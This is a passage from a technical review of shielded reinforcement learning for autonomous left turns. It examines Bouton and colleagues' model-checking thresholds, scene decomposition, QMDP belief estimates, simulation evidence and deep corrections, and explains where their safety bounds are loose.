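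This did not always produce safe behaviour. In an aircraft-avoidance test with a permitted risk of 5%, the final policies had an average risk of 8.3%. The agent had more data on the route it already used, so that route looked safer than less familiar ones, and the shield kept it there. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield, like Bouton and colleagues', does not account for risk from earlier steps, but this test does not separate the effects of that weakness from those of errors in the learned model.

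### When the state is uncertain

The workshop paper also assumes full observation. In their 2020 paper on model checking, Bouton and colleagues show how to compute a success probability from a belief instead.

They turn the requirement into a reward. The agent receives 1 when it reaches a state from which it is certain to satisfy the formula, and the run ends there. Every other step earns 0, and there is no discounting. A run therefore earns either 1 or 0 in total, so the expected reward is the probability of success:

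$$\Pr{}^{\max}(b \models \varphi) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R(s_t, \pi(b_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0 \sim b\right]$$

Here b is the starting belief, φ is the formula and π is the policy. An "until" formula needs nothing more, but a requirement with several parts, such as "pick up a good rock, never pick up a bad one and reach the exit", also needs a record of progress. The researchers track progress by adding a small automaton to the state. The agent may not know whether the rock it picked up was good, so its belief covers the automaton's state too.

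No algorithm can solve this problem exactly in every case, so the researchers use SARSOP, an existing planning program that samples beliefs the agent is likely to reach under good policies. For each sampled belief, SARSOP stores a vector with one number per state. The average of those numbers, weighted by the belief, is a lower bound on the best achievable success probability, and SARSOP uses the vector that gives the highest bound. It also keeps an upper bound and tries to narrow the gap between the bounds at the starting belief.

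For the robot that had to visit two cells of a slippery grid and avoid a third, the lower bound was 0.904 and the upper bound 0.914. Its success rate over 10,000 simulated runs settled near the lower bound. For a rover that had to bring back a good rock without touching a bad one, a problem with 12,545 states, the lower bound was 0.979 and the gap between the bounds was 0.0009 after 87 seconds. A third problem, in which a drone had to cross a 7 × 7 grid undetected, was harder even though it had only 2,402 states. After three and a half hours, the program reached its memory limit with a gap of 0.019, almost twice the target of 0.01. The drone cannot see the ground agent, so its belief has to spread over many possible positions for that agent, as a driver's would at a blind corner.

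If the agent follows the policy that SARSOP returns, the lower bound applies to the whole run, so it accounts for small risks adding up. But a shield for a learning agent needs a bound for each action at any belief the agent may reach, including beliefs that SARSOP may have explored little.

It also needs much greater precision, because a gap of 0.01 is 100 times the risk that the left-turn threshold permits. The tests covered a grid world, a drone and a rover, but not driving. The method also requires a finite set of states, and even the intersection with only a pedestrian has 29,580 joint states on the workshop paper's grid, more than twice as many as the largest rover problem.

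### Evidence from simulation

Since the proof gives only a loose bound, much of the evidence for the agent's safety comes from the simulations. The trained agent had no collisions in 10,000 turns in each of the three scenes. For a single scene, this puts the collision rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, a limit three times the permitted risk. A policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 10,000 turns without a collision.

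The simulations rule out a collision rate of 0.22%, the highest the proof allows. At that rate, the agent would have crashed about 22 times in the scene with one car, and the chance of no crashes would be well under one in a billion. Pooling the three scenes gives 30,000 turns without a collision and lowers the upper limit on their average collision rate to about 0.01%. This is decent evidence that the agents met the target in the simulator, although it averages over three separately trained policies.

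Bouton and colleagues read the threshold as "0.9999 certainty on safety" and believe it is strict enough to prevent collisions in their simulator. It would be much too loose for a real car, because at one collision in 10,000 turns, a car that made ten such turns a day would crash about once every three years. To support a limit of one collision in a million turns at the same level of confidence, the researchers would need about three million turns without a collision.

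More runs in the same simulator would not test the traffic model or show how often real drivers fail to yield, because the simulated car and pedestrian follow the same rules that the model checker used to compute P_S. The simulations can still reveal errors from the grid, interpolation and the build-up of small risks, since the simulator moves road users continuously and runs whole drives.

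## Extending the method to many and hidden road users

For the scene-decomposition paper, Bouton and colleagues computed success probabilities for what they call the canonical scenario, which contains the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian. It has roughly 23 million states, which a computer can work through in advance by running value iteration in parallel.

Each car has 793 possible states on the workshop paper's grid, so a second car raises the total to 18.6 billion. The table stores a success probability for each of the four accelerations in each state, so at four bytes per number it would grow from about 0.4 gigabytes to about 300. A third car would take it to more than 200,000 gigabytes, and ordinary intersections often have even more road users.

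Solving for one road user at a time would take much less computation, but it doesn't account for the gaps that open when a car stops for a pedestrian. For this reason, Bouton had proposed groups of three in his doctoral plans.

The traffic model also changed. Before crossing, the pedestrian now considers how soon a car could arrive, whereas the workshop paper's pedestrian ignored traffic. The random part of the other car's acceleration now follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s², so hard acceleration and braking are more likely.

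### Splitting a scene and combining the answers

Kochenderfer had earlier helped develop a similar method for an aircraft avoiding several others. At the intersection, the program repeats these steps each time the ego vehicle makes a decision:

1. It lists the cars, pedestrians and obstacles in the scene, then adds one "absent" car and one "absent" pedestrian, which stand for road users that might still appear.
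2. It forms every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle.
3. For each combination and each acceleration, it looks up the success probability P_S in the table and gets the value Q from the neural network trained on the canonical scenario.
4. For each acceleration, it keeps the lowest P_S and the lowest Q found in any combination.

With b_i as the belief about combination i, the last step is:

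$$P_S(b,a) = \min_i P_S(b_i,a), \qquad Q(b,a) = \min_i Q(b_i,a)$$

The threshold rule then applies to these combined values.

In a scene with three cars, two pedestrians and one building, counting an absent car and an absent pedestrian as extra options gives 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 combinations. A joint calculation for the three cars and two pedestrians would have about two quadrillion states. If accelerating has a success probability of 0.99999 in eleven combinations and 0.98 in the twelfth, its combined value is 0.98, and the agent is not allowed to accelerate. Distant cars hardly affect the decision because their values are close to 1.

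As in the workshop paper, an action passes only if it passes in every combination. When no action passes, the ego vehicle now takes the acceleration with the highest combined P_S instead of braking hard.

The deep-corrections paper explains why taking the minimum is more cautious than taking the sum. Suppose accelerating has a value of 0.9 for each of nine distant pedestrians and −0.5 for a tenth who is close, while braking has a value of 0.7 for all ten. An agent that adds the values gets 7.6 for accelerating and 7.0 for braking, so it accelerates towards the tenth pedestrian. An agent that takes the minimum gets −0.5 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, so it brakes.

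As Bouton and colleagues describe, computation grows linearly with the number of cars or pedestrians if only one of the two increases. Doubling both roughly quadruples the number of combinations. With one pedestrian and a decision every 0.1 seconds, their program fell behind real time when there were more than seven cars. They suggested deciding every 0.5 seconds and evaluating the combinations in parallel.

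### Why the minimum is an upper limit

A drive through the whole scene succeeds only if the ego vehicle avoids every road user. Under any policy, its chance of doing so is at most its chance of avoiding the road users in any one combination, and P_S is the highest possible value of the latter. If the road users in each combination move as they would if nobody else were there, the joint success probability is therefore at most the minimum P_S across the combinations. This minimum is only an upper bound, and a guarantee would need a lower bound.

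Small risks from different road users can add up, just as small risks at successive steps do. Suppose ten cars each pose an independent risk of 0.0001. The minimum success probability is still 0.9999, but the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.999, so the total risk is about ten times the risk implied by the minimum.

A stricter threshold, such as 0.99999 for ten cars, may not offset this, because the risks do not all refer to the same policy. For each combination, P_S assumes that the ego vehicle will go on to do whatever is safest for that combination. For example, the ego vehicle may be partway through its turn, with one car approaching the lane it is crossing and another approaching the lane it is about to enter. Holding its speed for one more step may be safe with respect to the first car if the ego vehicle then accelerates, and safe with respect to the second if it then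 brakes. Both success probabilities, and therefore their minimum, can be close to 1, although the ego vehicle cannot both accelerate and brake. The canonical scenario prevents this kind of conflict between one car and one pedestrian, but not between two cars or two pedestrians.

Bouton and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the minimum could be "overly conservative" in crowds. This can also happen, because road users affect one another. Suppose a car is about to stop for a nearby pedestrian while a second pedestrian stands far away. In the combination with the nearby pedestrian, the model predicts that the car will stop. In the combination with the distant one, nothing makes the car stop, so pulling out looks dangerous. The minimum uses this second result, so the ego vehicle waits unnecessarily. In the same crowd, the ego vehicle may also be accepting several small risks whose total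 is too high. The researchers suggest a larger canonical scenario to capture more of these interactions, but each added car multiplies the size of the table by 793.

Jansen and colleagues kept every moving adversary in one joint safety model. They reduced its size by leaving out information that matters only for the reward. In their experiments, this made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. A joint model avoids the errors that come from taking the minimum, but it still grows exponentially with the number of adversaries. Jansen and colleagues also wrote that the similar method of Bouton and colleagues "does not consider scalability issues of formal verification". Scene decomposition lets the ego vehicle handle more road users, but the model checker still covers only three at a time.

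Later work gives conditions under which separate shields provide a joint guarantee. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each controlled agent its own shield and lets it rely on guarantees about the other agents' behaviour. In a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, for example, a car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, so it has no safe shield of its own unless it can assume something about that car's behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes all the local shields in one shared calculation and proves that they are sound in combination. Both methods require the other agents to have shields too. Human drivers and pedestrians have none, so the ego vehicle cannot rely on such guarantees at an intersection.

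### Estimating what the car cannot see

The table and the value network both require the positions and speeds of the road users. To estimate these from imperfect sensors, Bouton and colleagues trained five recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Each network receives the observed states of the ego vehicle, the other car and the pedestrian, along with the position and size of an obstacle. It predicts where the car and the pedestrian really are, how they are moving, and the probability that each is present. The five predictions together form the belief.

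The training data came from 3,000 simulated drives of 40 seconds each. The researchers gave each network a different part of the data and different random starting weights so that their predictions would differ. In one example, the ego vehicle waits at the stop line while a building hides part of the road. The predicted probability of a hidden car rises over time because a new car may enter undetected at every step. When a car comes into view, the networks' predictions move closer together.

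The standard tool would have been a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once. The researchers acknowledge that a filter could have worked here, since they knew the simulator's rules, and that they still needed to compare their method with one. They hoped a learned method could capture things that are hard to model, such as how often cars appear on a particular road or how hard they brake for pedestrians. They also assumed that the perception system never confuses one road user with another.

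Five predictions are a crude way to represent the belief when the safety threshold is 0.9999. The researchers trained each network to minimise its squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average of the possible positions. If a hidden car is equally likely to be 10 m or 50 m away, the best prediction by this measure is 30 m, where there may be no car. With enough data, all five networks could predict 30 m, and their agreement would look like certainty. The belief includes a rare but dangerous possibility only if at least one network predicts it.

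To choose an action from a belief, the researchers used an approximation called QMDP. It takes the values computed for fully visible states and averages them, weighting each state by its probability:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

The program treats P_S the same way, which in effect assumes that the ego vehicle is uncertain now but will see everything perfectly at the next step.

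Suppose a building hides a lane, and the probability that a car is near is 0.3. Going now always succeeds if the lane is clear and succeeds half the time if a car is near, so its average success probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. QMDP gives waiting a value of 1 in both cases, because it assumes the ego vehicle will see the lane at the next step and know when to go. If the building still hides the lane at the next step and the belief has not changed, the best achievable probability is still 0.85. QMDP would still give waiting a value of 1 at every step, so the ego vehicle could wait forever.

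The same optimism can lead to a crash. If the earlier example had one hidden car that could be in either lane, instead of two conflicting cars, holding speed would look safe in both cases, because the ego vehicle could accelerate or brake once it knew which lane the car was in. But if the car were still hidden at the next step, the ego vehicle would have to guess.

Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP overestimates the true value and gives the agent no reason to seek information. They argue that this matters little at an intersection, because the ego vehicle sees more as it moves towards its goal. This is plausible when the vehicle can creep forward safely, but less so when it gets a better view only after entering the path of traffic. In their 2020 paper, they list QMDP among the methods that can "only compute an upper bound" on the probability of success. The point-based method in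 that paper also gives a lower bound, but only for much smaller problems.

If the belief is accurate and the combinations do not affect one another, both QMDP and the minimum may overstate safety but never understate it. An action that fails the combined test would then also fail an exact test, but an action that passes could still fail the exact test. The combined test is therefore useful for filtering out dangerous actions, but passing it does not guarantee the level of safety that the threshold seems to imply.

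### The five test scenarios

No proof covers crowded or partly hidden scenes, so the evidence for the method's safety there comes from simulation. Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which the ego vehicle started from a standstill at a T-intersection. They measured the number of 0.1-second steps to the goal and the collision rate. In the scenarios with imperfect sensors, errors in measured position and speed had standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, in addition to the missed and false detections.

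| Scenario | Sensors | What it was meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| One car going straight | Imperfect | Belief updater under sensor noise |
| One car, hidden at the start | Imperfect, with an obstacle | Belief updater under occlusion |
| One car and one pedestrian | Perfect | Use of gaps when the car yields |
| One car that yields once the ego vehicle enters | Perfect | Interaction with the ego vehicle |
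| A steady flow of cars and pedestrians | Imperfect, with obstacles | Scene decomposition |

The researchers compared five policies. Safe RL was the full method. Ordinary RL used the same belief updater and scene decomposition but had no model checker, and its training included a penalty of 1 for collisions. A rule-based driver ran with and without the belief updater. The "safe rule-based" driver followed the same rules but took the safest action whenever the model checker rejected the one the rules chose.

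In the first two scenarios, the belief updater reduced the rule-based driver's collisions. In the first scenario, ordinary RL crashed more often than the rule-based driver even though it had the updater, so better estimates alone did not make it cautious. When the car was hidden at the start, safe RL had no collisions and took about as long as the other policies.

With perfect sensors, ordinary RL was fastest but had the most collisions, while the other policies performed similarly to each other. The researchers designed these two scenarios to show the benefit of treating three road users together. But they did not test a version of their method that considered road users one at a time, so the results do not show how much the larger canonical scenario helped. The rule-based driver could also use the gap when a car slowed for a pedestrian.

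Differences in speed became large only in the steady flow of traffic, where cars and pedestrians appeared with probability 0.1 at each step. There, ordinary RL finished about twice as fast as the rule-based drivers. Safe RL took about as long as ordinary RL and was much safer, so the model checker slowed the learned policy only slightly. The model checker also did not make the handwritten rules efficient, which suggests that the speed came from learning and the safety from the restriction on actions. These results are the best evidence for scene decomposition, since the agent had trained with only one car and one pedestrian.

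In one of these drives, the ego vehicle entered the intersection when no approaching car posed a risk, stopped in the middle while two pedestrians crossed, and then drove on. Bouton and colleagues call this behaviour "safe and intelligent". The ego vehicle did not wait for an empty road, but stopping in the intersection is safe only if the prediction about approaching cars is right.

The paper reports no collisions in 10,000 simulations for the "masked" policies, apparently the two limited by the model checker. If the crowded scenario had carried a risk of 0.001 per turn, as in the example with ten cars, 10,000 turns would have produced about ten collisions. The minimum and QMDP therefore probably caused smaller errors in this simulator than they could in the worst case. However, the belief updater had learned from the same simulator, so the experiment did not test it on unfamiliar traffic.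 The researchers proposed training it on data from a real car's perception system.

### Learning to correct the combined value

The deep-corrections paper offers a way to recover some of the performance that decomposition loses. Bouton and colleagues kept the combined value as a first estimate and trained a neural network δ to supply the difference between it and the true value:

$$Q^*(s,a) \approx \min_i Q_i^*(s_i,a) + \delta(s,a;\theta)$$

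Here θ stands for the network's weights. The idea comes from engineering design, where a fast, rough model plus a learned correction can replace many runs of a slow one. The correction network takes the whole scene as input, so it can learn interactions that the separate solutions leave out. Training follows ordinary deep Q-learning, except that the separate solutions stay fixed. If the first estimate were perfect, the network would only have to learn to output zero.

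The researchers tested this at a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. The car approached at 6 to 8 m/s and had 20 seconds to get past. They gave every method one million training steps. For the corrected policies, half of these steps went to the problem with a single pedestrian and half to the correction.

| Method | Average time without correction | Average time with correction |
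|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the values | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Sum of the values | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Deep Q-learning on the full problem | 10.70 s | – |

These are the fastest policies that had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs. The correction cut the crossing time by 13% when the researchers combined values by the minimum, but by only 2% when they used the sum. It also stopped the minimum-based policy from sometimes braking after it had passed the crosswalk. Even without a correction, combining values by the minimum did better than training on the full problem.

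Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.3%. The simulated pedestrians also moved less erratically in the tests than in training, which made the tests easier.

Deep corrections have no safety guarantee. Bouton and colleagues give no proof that training converges, and they warn that a correction network with random starting weights can make the policy worse at first or converge to a poor solution.

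The correction could still work alongside a risk threshold if it changed only Q. The agent would choose better among the actions that meet the threshold, and a bad correction could not admit an action that fails it. But when the minimum of P_S is too cautious, the threshold would already have excluded the useful action, and correcting Q could not restore it. Correcting P_S with a neural network might restore it, but the limit on risk would then depend on a network whose errors nobody has bounded.
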